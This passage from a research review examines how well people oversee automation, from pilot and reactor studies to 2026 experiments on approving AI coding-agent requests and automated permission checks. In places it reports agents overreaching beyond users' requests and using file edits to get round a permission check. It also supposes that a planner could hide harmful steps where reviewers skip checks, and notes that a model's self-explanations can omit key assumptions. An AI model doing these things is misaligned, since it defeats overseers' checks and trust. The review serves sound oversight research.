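Few of the original papers reported the size of their effects, so the meta-analysis uses rankings. It ranks the conditions in each experiment twice, once by degree of automation and once by how well people performed, treating differences that weren't statistically significant as ties. It then uses Kendall's tau to measure how well the two rankings agree. Tau is 1 if performance always improves with more automation, −1 if it always gets worse, and 0 if there is no consistent relationship.

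| Measure | Experiments | Average correlation with more automation |
|---|---|---|
| Performance while the automation works | 16 | +0.51 |
| Manual performance after it breaks down | 9 | −0.34 |
| Situation awareness | 11 | −0.29 |
| Workload that people report | 12 | −0.24 |

Onnasch and colleagues call this the lumberjack effect, after the saying that the higher trees are, the farther they fall. The effect was stronger in six experiments that compared aids for understanding a situation with aids that also chose or carried out an action. In those experiments, the correlation was +0.68 for routine performance and −0.90 for performance after a breakdown. They conclude that people become much more vulnerable when the machine starts choosing actions, which they attribute to the generation effect.

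An agent that proposes a plan is past that point, even if a person can veto the plan. Drexler's menu of options would keep the person on the safer side, provided the options really differed and the person weighed them. An agent that reported its findings and asked the user what to do next would do the same, although few people would tolerate that for routine work.

The evidence for a sharp boundary is weaker than the figure of −0.90 suggests. Judging by the correlations for the individual experiments, only two of the six measured manual performance after a breakdown, and both came from Manzey's group. In one of them, the life-support experiment described above, the aid did not harm later manual control when it chose the repair steps but left the student to perform them. Harm appeared only when the aid also performed the steps, and it was weak. That would put the boundary one stage later,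 between choosing an action and carrying it out, which also fits Kaber and Endsley's results on recovery.

Most agents combine the two stages, so the exact position of the boundary matters little, but it does matter for a user who reads an agent's suggested commands and then types them in by hand. Evidence from the life-support task suggests that this user would keep more skill than one who clicks "approve", but may be no better at noticing a wrong suggestion.

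The meta-analysis also deals more with taking over from automation than with approving its actions. The clearest harm it finds is poor manual control after automation fails completely, which matters to a user who has to repair an agent's work. It counts accepting bad advice only indirectly, as one of several signs of poor situation awareness. Jamieson and Skraaning doubt that results like these can predict performance in complex professional work.

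### Monitoring automation that seems to work

In the best-known experiment on complacency, reported in *Performance consequences of automation-induced 'complacency'* (Parasuraman, Molloy and Singh, 1993), 40 people flew a simple simulator for four half-hour sessions. They steered and managed the fuel by hand while an automatic routine monitored the system for malfunctions. They were supposed to catch any malfunction the routine missed, but did not have to approve anything.

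The routine's reliability stayed either low or high for some people and switched between the two every ten minutes for others. After about 20 minutes, people with the constant routine were catching substantially fewer of its misses than people with the changing one. When monitoring was their only task, people caught the misses very efficiently, and the routine's reliability made no difference.

This result supports the prediction that reviewers with no other task will do better, but it is about monitoring, so it applies most directly to someone who has switched on automatic approval and is supposed to monitor the agent while writing something else. It compares constant with changing reliability, so it doesn't by itself show that people miss more as a machine becomes more reliable.

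Agents may resemble the changing routine, since the same agent can be excellent at one kind of task and error-prone at another. The protection this variation gives will weaken as agents improve.

### Rare targets

The closest laboratory evidence on how well people catch rare dangerous requests comes from research on visual search, in which people look for a target such as a weapon in an X-ray of a bag. Wolfe, Horowitz and Kenner (2005) started this line of work with an artificial baggage-screening task. *Comparing Breast Screening Protocols* recounts that the miss rate rose fourfold when they cut the share of bags with a target from 50 per cent to 1 per cent.

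Researchers had long known that people watching for brief signals miss rare ones. *Use-inspired basic research in medical image perception* points out that screening differs because the image stays on the screen until the searcher moves on. A request at an approval gate also stays until the overseer responds. Searchers still miss rare targets in screening, so the effect of rarity doesn't depend on the time pressure that agents remove.

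Many later experiments found the same thing. *The role of feedback in the low-prevalence effect* (Caruso, Fox and colleagues, 2026), a meta-analysis of 29 publications, describes miss rates rising from 10 per cent to 30 or 40 per cent through changes in prevalence alone. People mostly remain as able as before to tell a target from a harmless object, but they want more evidence before they call something a target. They may also stop searching sooner. A reviewer affected in this way would still recognise a dangerous command if someone pointed to it, but would treat more of the uncertain ones as safe.

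Experts also miss more targets when targets are rare. *Even expert mammographers can miss breast cancer cases* summarises a study by Evans, Birdwell and Wolfe in which professionals missed 30 per cent of cancers that appeared among their normal clinical cases, but 12 per cent of the same cancers in a set where cancer was common.

The rarity of a particular kind of target also matters. *Super Rare Items Are Most Likely to Be Missed*, from the Association for Psychological Science, describes a game in which players looked for 78 kinds of illegal item. They spotted 92 per cent of the items that appeared more than 1 per cent of the time, but only 27 per cent of those that appeared less than 0.15 per cent of the time. Dangerous agent actions also come in many kinds. If two requests in a thousand are dangerous, a request that would send customer records to the wrong company may come up only once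 in a hundred thousand, and a reviewer may never have seen one.

Why people miss rare targets affects which remedies could work. Some misses are slips of the hand. A person who has pressed "no target" hundreds of times presses it again too quickly. In some experiments, people caught these mistakes when they could correct their last response, so a short delay in which the user can still cancel might help at a gate. But Dewis, Hout and colleagues (2026), in *Low prevalence targets are primarily missed due to mind wandering*, studied 60 people and attribute most misses to wandering attention, which a cancel button does not address.

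Researchers have had little success in removing the effect, which *Reducing the low-prevalence effect with probe trials* calls "particularly stubborn". *Individual differences predict low prevalence visual search performance* describes seven remedies that Wolfe and colleagues tried, including pairing up searchers and forcing people to answer more slowly. Only short bursts in which targets were common and people learned whether they had been right raised detection, and these also raised false alarms. In *Graded prioritisation of targets in search*, paying more for rare targets improved detection, but prevalence still had a stronger influence than reward. *Comparing Breast Screening Protocols* reports that planting extra targets didn't improve sensitivity over having two people read each image.

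Caruso and colleagues describe several experiments in which people missed rare targets more often if they were told after each answer whether it was correct. In some of these, including one on identifying abnormal blood cells, the extra misses disappeared without feedback, for experts as well as beginners. This is probably because people learn from feedback how rare the targets are.

Someone approving an agent's requests rarely gets a verdict on each decision. But they see the work continue smoothly after nearly every approval, and probably learn from this too that danger is rare. This feedback is unreliable, because an approval that leaks a password can look just like one that doesn't. Feedback on planted errors should instead make danger seem more common. In a mammography task, exaggerated feedback about misses made people too ready to report cancer. A team that plants errors should therefore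 expect reviewers to refuse more sound requests, and should count those refusals.

None of these experiments used an agent's requests, so their numbers may not carry over. The meta-analysis covers low-prevalence conditions between 1 and 30 per cent, and dangerous requests may be rarer. Whether a request is dangerous can also depend on the task, since deleting a folder may be right in one and disastrous in another, while a gun in an X-ray is a target whatever its owner intended. The effect does extend beyond searching for objects, though. In one experiment, people checking whether two photographs showed the same unfamiliar face also missed rare mismatches when they received feedback.

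### One operator and several vehicles

Military researchers have studied how many uncrewed vehicles one person can supervise. The simplest estimate divides the time a vehicle can run without attention by the time each interaction takes, and adds one:

N = NT / IT + 1

If an agent can work for 200 seconds between requests and each review takes 40 seconds, one reviewer can keep six agents busy. This assumes that the reviewer moves from one agent to the next without delay and never loses track of what each is doing.

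Cummings and Mitchell (2008) added those delays to the estimate, using a simulation of several uncrewed aircraft. Aircraft had to wait while the operator worked out what was happening, dealt with another aircraft, or hadn't noticed that one needed help. The predicted number of aircraft fell by up to 67 per cent, and the largest delays came from lost situation awareness. Even when the aircraft acted on their own unless the operator objected, the prediction fell by 36 per cent. A similar reduction would reduce the six agents to about four.

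Cummings and Guerlain (2007) asked 42 US Navy personnel to supervise 8, 12 or 16 simulated missiles in flight and redirect them to new targets. With 16 missiles, performance fell on three measures, and situation awareness also fell. The results suggested that performance declines noticeably once operators are busy more than about 70 per cent of the time. A reviewer who needs 40 seconds per request would reach that level at 63 requests an hour, while 90 requests would fill the whole hour.

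Unlike missiles, agents can wait for an answer, so the vehicle studies are most useful for estimating how many agents a person can supervise before someone has to choose between delay and hasty approval. They are less useful for estimating how many bad requests get through beyond that point. More automation doesn't reliably raise the number one person can supervise. In one of the 16 experiments on routine performance in the meta-analysis, people planning routes for uncrewed aircraft did worse with more automation even while it was working.

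### What these experiments leave out

The participants were students in 14 of the 18 experiments in the meta-analysis. The experiments with experts showed no clear difference, but there were too few to settle the matter. When a plan looks odd, a senior programmer can draw on years of knowledge that students with a day's training lack, so the student results may be too pessimistic about errors that experience helps people recognise. The mammography results give less reason to expect that experts will stay alert to rare errors.

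Short sessions probably bias the results in the other direction. Manzey and colleagues warn that habits and loss of skill develop over months or years in real work, while their student participants had only a few hours. The weak effects they found on manual control may therefore understate the problem.

Experimenters in automation studies often plant a single failure, because people behave differently after they have seen one. This design measures the response to a first surprise well, but it gives only one yes-or-no result per person. In the life-support experiment, the difference between 36 and 50 per cent was two students. The design also doesn't show how people respond to the fifth or fiftieth failure, and users of coding agents see failures all the time. For them, the relevant surprise is an unfamiliar kind of failure from a system whose usual mistakes they know well.

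The displays differ as well. Students in the life-support task checked numbers and graphs that came from the simulated plant, independently of the aid. A person approving an agent's plan often has only the agent's own description, which makes the check harder. On the other hand, the aid gave only a diagnosis and a list of steps. It couldn't explain its reasoning, answer questions or persuade a doubtful student.

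Finally, these experiments had no adversary trying to evade the person's checks. The experimenters chose the aid's one wrong diagnosis in advance, regardless of which checks each student tended to skip. Students whose aid acted once they confirmed often skipped the checks that required them to intervene in the system. A planner that had learned this about its reviewers could put a harmful step where only such a check would reveal it.

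## Simulator studies with pilots and plant operators

Human-factors researchers have tested airline pilots and licensed reactor operators in simulators to see whether experience helps. Most of the groups were small, but in two of the experiments pilots had to judge a machine's proposal, much as a person does when asked to approve an agent's action.

### Consenting to a proposed descent

The closest older counterpart of an approval gate appears in Olson and Sarter's *Management by consent in human-machine systems* (2001). In the study, 30 Boeing 757 pilots flew eight descents while responding to clearances, which are air traffic controllers' instructions on matters such as altitude and route. The cockpit automation proposed how to carry out each clearance, and the pilot could refuse the proposal.

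Every descent contained a different conflict for the pilot to notice. Some were goal conflicts, in which the clearance was wrong, and others were implementation conflicts, in which the clearance was sound but the automation carried it out badly. *Informed consent in distributed cognitive systems* (Olson and Sarter, 1999) divides these further. The charity examples in the table below are invented.

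| Conflict | In the cockpit | At the charity's approval gate |
|---|---|---|
| Impossible goal | The clearance is to descend to an altitude above the aircraft | The plan is to email donors who gave only a postal address |
| Inappropriate goal | The clearance breaks another constraint or regulation | The plan is to write to people who opted out |
| Too little | The automation does less than the pilot expects | The agent removes duplicates from only one of two lists |
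| Too much | The automation does more than the pilot expects | The agent also detaches tax receipts |
| Wrong method | The automation does the task in an undesirable way | The agent matches donors by surname and address |

Pilots often failed to notice the conflict and so let the automation go ahead, especially when they were short of time. They did particularly badly on implementation conflicts, and most often missed those in which the automation did more than they expected.

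This fits the prediction that reviewers will catch a wrong goal more often than a wrong detail. It also identifies side effects as a kind of detail they are especially likely to miss. A manager who has approved a deletion will probably check that the right records are on the list, but nothing prompts them to check whether the agent will also alter the receipts.

Olson and Sarter blame poor feedback from the automation and pilots' difficulty in predicting what it would do. Prediction matters because, according to *Identifying and Mitigating the Risks of Cockpit Automation* (Olson, 2001), pilots of highly automated aircraft have largely stopped scanning all their instruments. They check particular ones to confirm that the system is doing what they expect, so they can easily miss a change they never thought of.

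Olson gives the example of a pilot who enters a new landing runway into the flight computer. Some flight computers then erase the altitude restrictions for the descent, because their designers assumed that a new runway would need a new descent path. If the new runway is parallel to the old one, controllers still expect the aircraft to meet those restrictions, and pilots often don't notice that the restrictions are gone. At an approval gate, a complete list of what will change should therefore protect better against unnoticed changes than a summary built around the user's request.

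The list also has to be easy to read. In one simulator study that Olson cites, nearly a quarter of the pilots who opened the page with the information needed to spot an error still missed the error. The page was crowded with similar-looking numbers.

Olson and Sarter also compared text displays with graphic ones. Olson (1999), in *Supporting Coordination in Widely Distributed Cognitive Systems*, lists time pressure, high trust in air traffic control and low trust in the automation as factors in poor detection, but doesn't list display type. Trust in air traffic control has a clear parallel, since a reviewer may approve an agent's plan because a respected colleague wrote the original request. The link between poor detection and low trust in automation is harder to explain, but it is a reason to doubt that telling reviewers to be more suspicious of agents would be enough.

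Olson describes a 1999 simulator study of a system that automatically loaded clearances into the flight computer. Pilots who used it knew less about the aircraft's current state and were less likely to notice a clearance to "descend" to an altitude above them. When the aircraft climbed, some reacted late or tried to fix an autopilot that was working properly. Entering the altitude by hand probably gave pilots an extra chance to compare it with their current altitude, and one-click approval of an agent's action removes a similar chance to check it.

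These pilots were in a moving aircraft, whereas a person at an approval gate can usually stop and think. The extra time should prevent some misses but not all, because time pressure made detection worse but wasn't the only cause of the misses. The experiment may also overstate how well pilots detect conflicts, because all eight descents contained one. Research on rare targets suggests that people would miss more if conflicts were as uncommon as dangerous requests usually are.

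### A poor route, suggested early

In most approval gates, the reviewer sees the agent's plan before making one of their own. Layton, Smith and McCoy (1994), in *Design of a Cooperative Problem-Solving System for En-Route Flight Planning*, tested what this does to people's judgement. They asked 30 airline pilots, who had flown commercially for an average of 9,300 hours, to reroute flights around storms. Each pilot used one of three versions of a planning tool:

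- With the sketching version, pilots drew a route on a map by clicking one navigation point after another, and the computer worked out details such as fuel and arrival time.
- The second version added routes on request. Pilots could set limits on turbulence and rain and ask for the shortest route within them.
- The third version had both tools, but also displayed a suggested route as soon as the problem appeared.

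Ten pilots used each version, and all 30 worked through the same four flights. On the third flight, from Cheyenne to San Antonio, the computer first suggested a poor route. It went east, between two severe thunderstorms that could have merged, because the software treated the weather forecast as certain. A western route was better, and the computer would have found one if the pilot had allowed light turbulence and light rain.

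| | Sketching only | Routes on request | Route suggested at the start |
|---|---|---|---|
| First flight: chose the computer's route | 2 of 10 | 9 of 10 | 9 of 10 |
| Third flight: chose the poor eastern route | 1 of 10 | 3 of 10 | 4 of 10 |
| Third flight: worked out routes in more than one direction | 5 of 10 | 3 of 10 | 9 of 10 |

The difference between one pilot and four could easily be chance. The first flight gives firmer evidence that the tools changed how pilots thought, although every route they chose for it was reasonable. Pilots who sketched had to choose each leg, so they zoomed in on the point where the shortest route turned close to the storm. Many then wondered whether the forecast might be wrong, and six of the ten stayed farther from the storm. Nearly all the pilots with the other two versions looked at the computer's route on the national map and decided it looked fine.

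A person reviewing an agent's plan also sees a finished product with little detail. Whoever writes a plan has to decide how to match duplicate donors, and may realise while doing so that couples share an address. A reviewer who reads "remove duplicates" doesn't have to make that decision, so isn't prompted to notice the shared addresses.

On the third flight, nine of the ten pilots who saw the suggestion first worked out an alternative to it. Several drew the western route but rejected it because they saw moderate turbulence near its end. They then fell back on the eastern route without examining it as critically. One of them later told the experimenters that the western route was better than the one he had chosen.

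Layton and colleagues therefore call "overreliance" too shallow an explanation. Nine of these ten pilots would have met a company's requirement to consider an alternative before approving a plan, yet four of the ten still chose the poor route. Requiring reviewers to apply the same test to both plans would probably help more.

Some pilots working without suggestions also chose poor routes. On the second flight, four of the ten sketching pilots chose a route that took about eight minutes longer and used about 3 per cent more fuel. Three of the sketching pilots hadn't looked at the winds. On the third flight, one pilot went all the way around the storms and used 24 per cent more fuel than the better western route required. Another sketched the poor eastern route unprompted, through a series of choices that each seemed sensible.

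Layton and colleagues suggest that the computer offer the best route in each direction, so that the pilot has to look at the weather to choose between them. They didn't test this idea in this experiment. Drexler's menu of strategies would work in the same way. Layton and colleagues also warn that people may fixate on the options they are given and overlook a better one, or fail to notice that an option is bad.

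### False indications and accountable pilots

The flight planner gave pilots a judgement about the future that they could reasonably have disputed, but automation can also misreport current conditions. In *Automation Bias*, Mosier, Skitka and colleagues asked pilots used to highly computerised cockpits to fly simulated flights. The pilots could make a commission error by following a false indication, or an omission error by missing a problem that the automation didn't flag.

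The experimenters also varied whether pilots had to account for their performance, and this made no significant difference. But pilots who said they felt accountable for how they used the automation checked it against other instruments more often and made fewer errors. This result comes from a post hoc analysis, so it can't show that feeling accountable caused the checking, and careful pilots may be more likely to feel accountable. Either way, an organisation shouldn't expect much from a rule that makes the person who clicks "approve" accountable for the result.

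Mosier and colleagues also found that pilots describing their decisions were likely to "remember" cues that had never appeared. Some of Manzey's students similarly misreported a gauge. A reviewer who has to write a reason for each approval may therefore sincerely cite evidence they never saw.

Skitka, Mosier and a NASA colleague, Mark Burdick, also had 80 student volunteers fly a basic simulator, half of them with an automated aid, according to Aviation Today's *Safety in Avionics* (2000). The other half relied on their instruments alone and responded correctly far more often. The size of the gap may not hold for professionals, but the comparison suggests that an imperfect aid can lead people to skip checks they would otherwise make.

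### Reactor crews who did not lose awareness

The best evidence against the laboratory pattern comes from a nuclear control room study, *The Absence of Degree of Automation Trade-Offs in Complex Work Settings* (Jamieson and Skraaning, 2020). Licensed operating crews carried out realistic procedures in a full-plant simulator, either by hand or with a computerised procedure system at one of three degrees of automation.

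Situation awareness increased with automation, the opposite of what the lumberjack effect predicts. The expected fall in workload and the expected harm to performance when something failed did not appear either. The effect on awareness was large. In an earlier paper, Jamieson and Skraaning had reported a partial eta squared of 0.30, which means that the trend across degrees of automation accounted for about 30 per cent of the variation in scores not explained by the design's other factors.

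They argue that a complex plant is fundamentally different from a task that students can learn in a few hours, because its behaviour emerges from many interacting parts. They also point to engineers who tried using levels of automation and gave up. Several airlines had based policies on a fixed order of levels, then found that pilots combine autopilots, automatic throttles and flight computers in ways that don't fit such an order. At a 2014 workshop on oil drilling, a speaker asked whether anyone found the levels useful, and nobody said yes.

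The complaints from airlines and drillers show that levels of automation are an awkward design tool, but they are little evidence of whether people notice a machine's mistakes. Jamieson and Skraaning's review of earlier experiments is more relevant to that question. Few experiments in the lumberjack meta-analysis tested people other than students. Only one of those, with air traffic controllers, measured manual performance after the automation failed, and it found no trend. So before the reactor experiment, there was almost no evidence either way about how professionals perform after automation fails.

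Wickens, Onnasch and two colleagues, who defend the laboratory pattern, replied the same year in *Absence of DOA Effect But No Proper Test of the Lumberjack Effect*. Their most serious objection is that the automation did not fail in the experiment. A valve in the plant failed to close, but the procedure system kept working. The lumberjack effect is about what happens when the automation itself stops or gives wrong advice. A system that helps crews manage faults could well improve their response to a stuck valve.

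They also question how the experiment measured awareness. After each scenario ended, operators rated how important various plant readings were. An operator could know that a valve's position matters without knowing whether the valve was open, and could answer partly from general knowledge of the plant. Because the ratings came afterward, they also may not reflect what operators knew during the scenario.

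Wickens and colleagues also object that the experiment had eight crews in each arrangement of the conditions, which may be too few to reveal a difference in how crews handled the failure. They add that it didn't measure routine performance, so it couldn't test whether better performance in normal running came with worse performance during failures. Finally, they think Jamieson and Skraaning gave too little weight to operators' reports of more out-of-the-loop problems as automation increased.

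The objection about the valve seems right, and it limits what we can conclude from the result about approval gates. The valve failure is like a tool failing while the agent reports the failure accurately. The reactor crews' performance is evidence that automation need not make people worse at handling that kind of problem, but it doesn't show what happens when the agent proposes the wrong action.

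Operators' own reports are weaker evidence for the lumberjack effect. Endsley's point that people judge their own awareness poorly applies even when their ratings support the effect. But experienced operators may sense that they would struggle in a harder emergency than the one tested.

In a further response, Jamieson and Skraaning saw no logical reason to dismiss null results and suspected that the effects outside the laboratory were trivially small. In 2024 they also argued that researchers define automation failure too narrowly. They would include cases where the automation works as designed but receives bad data, as when a faulty sensor triggers an automatic function. An agent that correctly applies prices from an out-of-date list would also count.

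Nobody has yet shown whether expert crews are worse at recovering from bad advice when the system giving it performs more of the task. Research continues, partly because companies developing advanced reactors have economic reasons to automate more. *A Level-of-Automation Testbed for Nuclear Power Plants* (2025) describes a new facility for such experiments.

Much of this argument is about whether people do worse as automation increases, but an approval gate can fail even when they don't. Olson and Sarter's pilots were all experienced professionals, yet they often missed conflicts in what the machine proposed. The results from the reactor crews therefore don't prove that expertise protects a reviewer. They do count against the assumption that giving an agent more of the work must leave the person understanding less. Automating a procedure may free a crew to watch the plant, as help with choosing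 targets seemed to free the students in Kaber and Endsley's box task.

Jamieson and Skraaning also list practical questions that research on levels of automation had not answered, such as whether operators should deal with many separate automated agents or with one that represents the rest, and whether one crew member should talk to the automation or everyone should hear the exchange. Anyone designing an orchestrator now faces the same choices. A single orchestrator gives the reviewer fewer messages to read, but it may also leave out of its summaries a disagreement between two of its agents that would have revealed a problem.

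### Displays that show the automation's reasoning

If poor feedback causes missed errors, designers can try to show more of what the automation is doing and why. A widely used 2014 model by Chen and colleagues divides this information into three levels. The first covers the automation's goals and intentions, the second its reasons, and the third the outcome it expects and how uncertain it is.

Mercado and colleagues (2016) tested these levels with people who directed several uncrewed vehicles. A software agent recommended plans, some of them wrong, and people decided which to use. They chose better when the display showed more of the agent's reasoning, without taking longer or reporting more workload. A systematic review by van de Merwe and colleagues (2024) also found that such displays can improve situation awareness and performance. The Mercado study is some of the most encouraging evidence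 for approval gates, because its participants judged proposals, as people do at an approval gate.

In experiments of this type, plans usually go wrong because the software calculates correctly but has no data on a change in the commander's aims, a vehicle short of fuel or a blocked road. A display that shows the plan's assumptions lets a person with newer information see the mismatch. If such a display showed the charity's manager that the agent had treated any two donors with the same surname and address as one person, the manager would probably think of the married couples.

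Skraaning and Jamieson's work on control rooms supports the same aim. Their 2024 classification of automation failures includes breakdowns that happen because operators can't see the system's goals, logic or current mode. On that view, a system that behaves as designed can still fail if the operator can't tell what it is doing.

But these displays are a weak guide to the explanations a language model writes about its own plan. Engineers decide in advance what a display will show, and the software normally fills it with the same values it used to make the plan. If the planner assumed 40 minutes of fuel, the display shows 40 minutes. A language model writes its explanation separately, so it can give a reason that played no part in the choice or leave out the most important assumption. Later experiments have measured how often agents' reports are incomplete.

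Gaps are also easier to see on a fixed display than in prose. An operator can see that the fuel field is empty, but a well-written paragraph still reads as complete even if it never mentions how the agent matched the donors. Fluent prose can also make a weak plan look much more attractive than a row of fuel and distance figures can.

The display studies apply better to information that ordinary software produces about an agent's actions, such as a list of the files it will change or the people it will email. This information doesn't depend on the model's honesty or self-knowledge, but it can still overwhelm people. Some of Layton's pilots used a map of forecast weather to plan the start of a flight, apparently without realising that it didn't show current conditions. Layton and colleagues concluded that extra data can go unused or mislead unless the display makes its meaning obvious.

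### What experienced pilots forget

Operators need to know the work to use even a good display. Casner, Geven and colleagues (2014), in *The Retention of Manual Flying Skills in the Automated Cockpit*, tested which skills pilots keep after long use of automation. Sixteen Boeing 747-400 pilots, averaging nearly 18,000 flight hours, flew a simulator with different parts of the automation turned off.

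The 16 pilots mostly handled the aircraft well, even though only two said they ever practised without the autopilot and the flight director, which shows pilots what control movements to make. During arrival, pilots flying without either strayed off course on only 1 of 48 assigned segments. They missed 7 of 48 speed targets, compared with 4 of 48 when the autopilot was flying.

The pilots had much more trouble keeping track of the flight. The experimenters asked them to navigate by radio beacons instead of the flight computer, a skill all of them had learned but none still practised. Fifteen of the 16 tuned the equipment correctly, so they had not forgotten how to operate it. Later in the flight, though, seven misjudged the point at which to abandon the landing, six flew the wrong heading afterwards and three descended below the permitted minimum. Only one pilot made none of the recorded errors.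 The serious mistakes came when pilots didn't consult the chart, work out where they were and decide what should happen next.

The experimenters also made instruments fail after secretly disabling the system that warns of such failures. Pilots nearly always said aloud that something was wrong, but they had more trouble working out what to do about it. When one altimeter gave false readings, 11 of the 16 pilots compared it with the others in the cockpit, but 12 strayed from their assigned altitude, including at least seven who had made the comparison. Practice with puzzling instruments during regular airline training made no difference, perhaps because it covered only a few familiar failures.

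About every two minutes, an experimenter asked the pilots what they were thinking about. With the flight computer on, they reported thoughts unrelated to the flight 20 per cent of the time, compared with 5 per cent when they had to navigate without it. Pilots whose minds wandered more made more navigation errors (a correlation of 0.56) and triggered more stall warnings when their airspeed readings failed (0.76). Casner and colleagues suggest that pilots lose their navigation skills unless they actively follow what the automation is doing.

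The experiment can't prove that automation caused the loss, because nobody had tested these pilots before they began to rely on it. With only 16 pilots, the correlations are also imprecise, and people whose minds wander may make more errors for other reasons. But a 1971 study found the same split between physical and mental skills. People who had stopped flying for four months kept most of their handling skill but lost much of their ability to recall procedures and keep track of the flight.

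Reviewing an agent's work depends almost entirely on the skills that faded. A programmer who has approved an agent's changes for a year may still be able to write a correct function. The greater risk is that they no longer know how the parts of the system fit together, and so can't see that a tidy change to one file will break another. If Casner's explanation is right, approving changes will preserve that knowledge only for reviewers who work out for themselves what each change should do. Those who only check that a plan looks reasonable would gradually lose it, and might not notice until they have to repair something an agent left.

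## Experiments on approving an agent's actions one at a time

In 2026, several teams tested approval gates directly by showing people an agent's requests and counting how many they refused. In most of these experiments, people approved or refused actions one at a time.

### One dangerous command among ordinary ones

The largest experiment appears in Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026). The company hired 1,053 testers through a research vendor for a coding study. They worked in a purpose-built environment and knew they were being evaluated, but not on what. Partway through each session, the experimenters replaced the text of one permission prompt with a clearly dangerous command. Nothing dangerous ran if a tester approved it.

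Of the testers, 143 (13.6 per cent) refused the command. The refusal rate was about 17 per cent early in a session and about 5 per cent after 50 or more earlier prompts.

Turan had called a study of real reviewers the obvious next step after the fatigue simulation. Even early in a session, the testers caught only about one dangerous command in six, while Turan's simulated reviewer caught 20 per cent at its most tired. Fatigue therefore explains only a small part of what the testers missed, and shorter sessions or more breaks could at best restore their early rate.

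The decline has more than one possible cause. Each session contained a single dangerous command, so a tester at the 60th prompt was more tired than one at the tenth but had also seen a longer run of harmless requests. Testers who got through 50 prompts may also have been the ones who read least. Anthropic doesn't say how it chose when to make each swap.

The paper also does not report how many harmless prompts the testers refused, which makes its low figures hard to interpret. People refuse about 3 per cent of all Claude Code permission prompts in ordinary use. If the testers refused harmless prompts at a similar rate, their 5 per cent refusal rate for harmful prompts late in a session was barely better than refusing at random.

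Programmers working on their own code might do better. The testers had little at stake, and some may have assumed that a research vendor wouldn't let a paid exercise damage anything. Approving a destructive command in a disposable environment isn't much of a mistake. But programmers might also do worse, because people who know they are being evaluated tend to be more careful. The test commands were also clearly dangerous, whereas an agent that goes wrong in real work often proposes something that looks like a sensible next step.

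Anthropic was also testing its own product. It published the result while announcing that an automated check would replace most permission prompts by default, so it had a commercial reason to show that people are poor at answering them. It hasn't published the list of commands, so outsiders can't judge how obvious the danger was.

Anthropic's evidence from real work also favours the automated check over manual approval, but it is weaker. The company had a model grade the harm in sessions from May and June 2026 that its safety systems had flagged. Of the sessions with manual approval, 6.3 per cent contained a seriously harmful action that the user hadn't explicitly requested, compared with 2.4 per cent of those with the automated check. But users chose their own mode, and those who follow Anthropic's advice to review high-stakes changes to production systems themselves put riskier work in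 the manual group.

### What a person adds to an automated check

Anthropic ran the same 1,053 commands through its automated check, which blocked 937 of them, or 89 per cent. Its catch rate did not fall as sessions got longer. The check blocked 800 commands that testers approved, and testers refused 6 that the check allowed. The other numbers follow by subtraction:

| | Check blocked it | Check allowed it | Total |
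|---|---|---|---|
| Tester refused it | 137 | 6 | 143 |
| Tester approved it | 800 | 110 | 910 |
| Total | 937 | 116 | 1,053 |

If either the tester or the check could stop a command, together they would have caught 943, or 89.6 per cent, about half a percentage point more than the check alone.

A second reviewer helps most by catching what the first misses. The testers refused 15 per cent of the commands that the check blocked but only 5 per cent of those it allowed. If their mistakes had been unrelated to the check's, they would have caught about 16 of the 116 commands it allowed, instead of 6.

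That small gain would take many hours of review. Suppose, as in the earlier example, that 2 requests in 1,000 are dangerous. At the testers' rate, a person would have to review about 88,000 requests to catch one dangerous command that the check had missed, which would take roughly 120 hours at five seconds per request. The real rate might be even lower, because people tend to miss rare targets. The check removes most of the dangerous commands before anyone sees them, so only about 1 in 4,500 of the remaining requests would be dangerous.

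By contrast, a careful reviewer who caught 80 per cent of the commands that the check missed would raise the total caught to about 98 per cent. So the experiment is good evidence against adding a hurried person who clicks through everything, but it provides little evidence about an expert who examines a few high-stakes actions.

Who has the final say also matters. If the check could only refer commands to testers, who could still approve them, and testers answered as they did in the experiment, they would have stopped only 137 of the 1,053 commands, or 13 per cent, and the check would have achieved nothing. People would probably be warier of a command if they knew software had objected to it, but nobody measured that here.

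*Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?* (Yan, 2026) comes closer to testing this arrangement. In the study, 113 people without a software background supervised an assistant through a scripted day of 18 actions. Seven of the actions, such as buying travel insurance or reading private messages, went beyond what the user had requested.

People who had to decide on every action blocked 59.6 per cent of the overreaching ones. For another group, a model let eight harmless actions run and sent people the other ten, including all seven that overreached. This group blocked 53.9 per cent of the overreaching actions, a difference that could be due to chance. Removing most of the harmless requests evidently didn't make people much better at blocking the overreaching ones. But both groups saw the same neutral descriptions, so a prominent warning might have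 worked better.

Some of these approvals were hardly errors. In the group that decided everything, 30 of 34 people let the assistant phone the airport to confirm a flight. The user hadn't requested the call but might well have welcomed it.

A third group set standing rules before the day began, choosing "allow", "ask" or "never" for each of four kinds of action. They chose "ask" for 114 of their 140 rules, then approved two-thirds of the overreaching actions they were asked about. Every request to read private data went beyond the task, so "never" would have blocked them all without blocking anything the task needed. But 23 of the 35 people chose "ask" for private data, and they approved 32 of the 46 requests they received. This group blocked less overreach than either of the others. Yan recruited some of its members later without random assignment, but found a similar result among those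 assigned at random.

People in all three groups felt about equally in control, so that feeling is a poor guide to whether a gate is working.

### Where automated checks fail

The 89 per cent figure is for obviously dangerous commands, and the same product does much worse on other kinds. Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* gives results for an earlier version. That version let file reads and edits within the project run unchecked and examined most other actions in two steps. A fast filter, tuned to err towards blocking, flagged suspicious actions, and a slower model then reasoned about whether to block them.

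*Measuring the Permission Gate* (Ji, Li and colleagues, 2026) independently tested the check on 128 server-administration tasks. Each request made the user's aim clear but left open how much the agent should touch or how risky the work was. The table combines these results with Anthropic's published results.

| Actions tested | Dangerous actions missed | Harmless actions blocked |
|---|---|---|
| 1,053 clearly dangerous commands | 11% | Not reported |
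| 52 real actions that went beyond the user's request | 17% | Not applicable |
| 1,000 synthetic attempts to send data outside | 5.7% | Not applicable |
| 10,000 ordinary actions by Anthropic staff | Not applicable | 0.4% |
| Ambiguous tasks, only actions the check examined | 70.3% | 31.9% |
| Ambiguous tasks, all actions that changed something | 81.0% | Not reported |

The miss rate of 17 per cent comes from only 52 real cases, so the true rate could plausibly be anywhere from about 9 to 30 per cent. The ambiguous tasks were a stress test, so their miss rates aren't estimates for ordinary work. More than a third of the actions in those tasks never reached the check because they were edits to project files. Agents sometimes used such edits to get the same effect as a command that the check would have examined. A user who assumes that the check covers every action would make the omission errors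 described earlier.

Anthropic has since strengthened the check. After the changes, its miss rate fell from 12 to 7 per cent on synthetic attacks that Apollo Research, a British AI safety company, designed against it.

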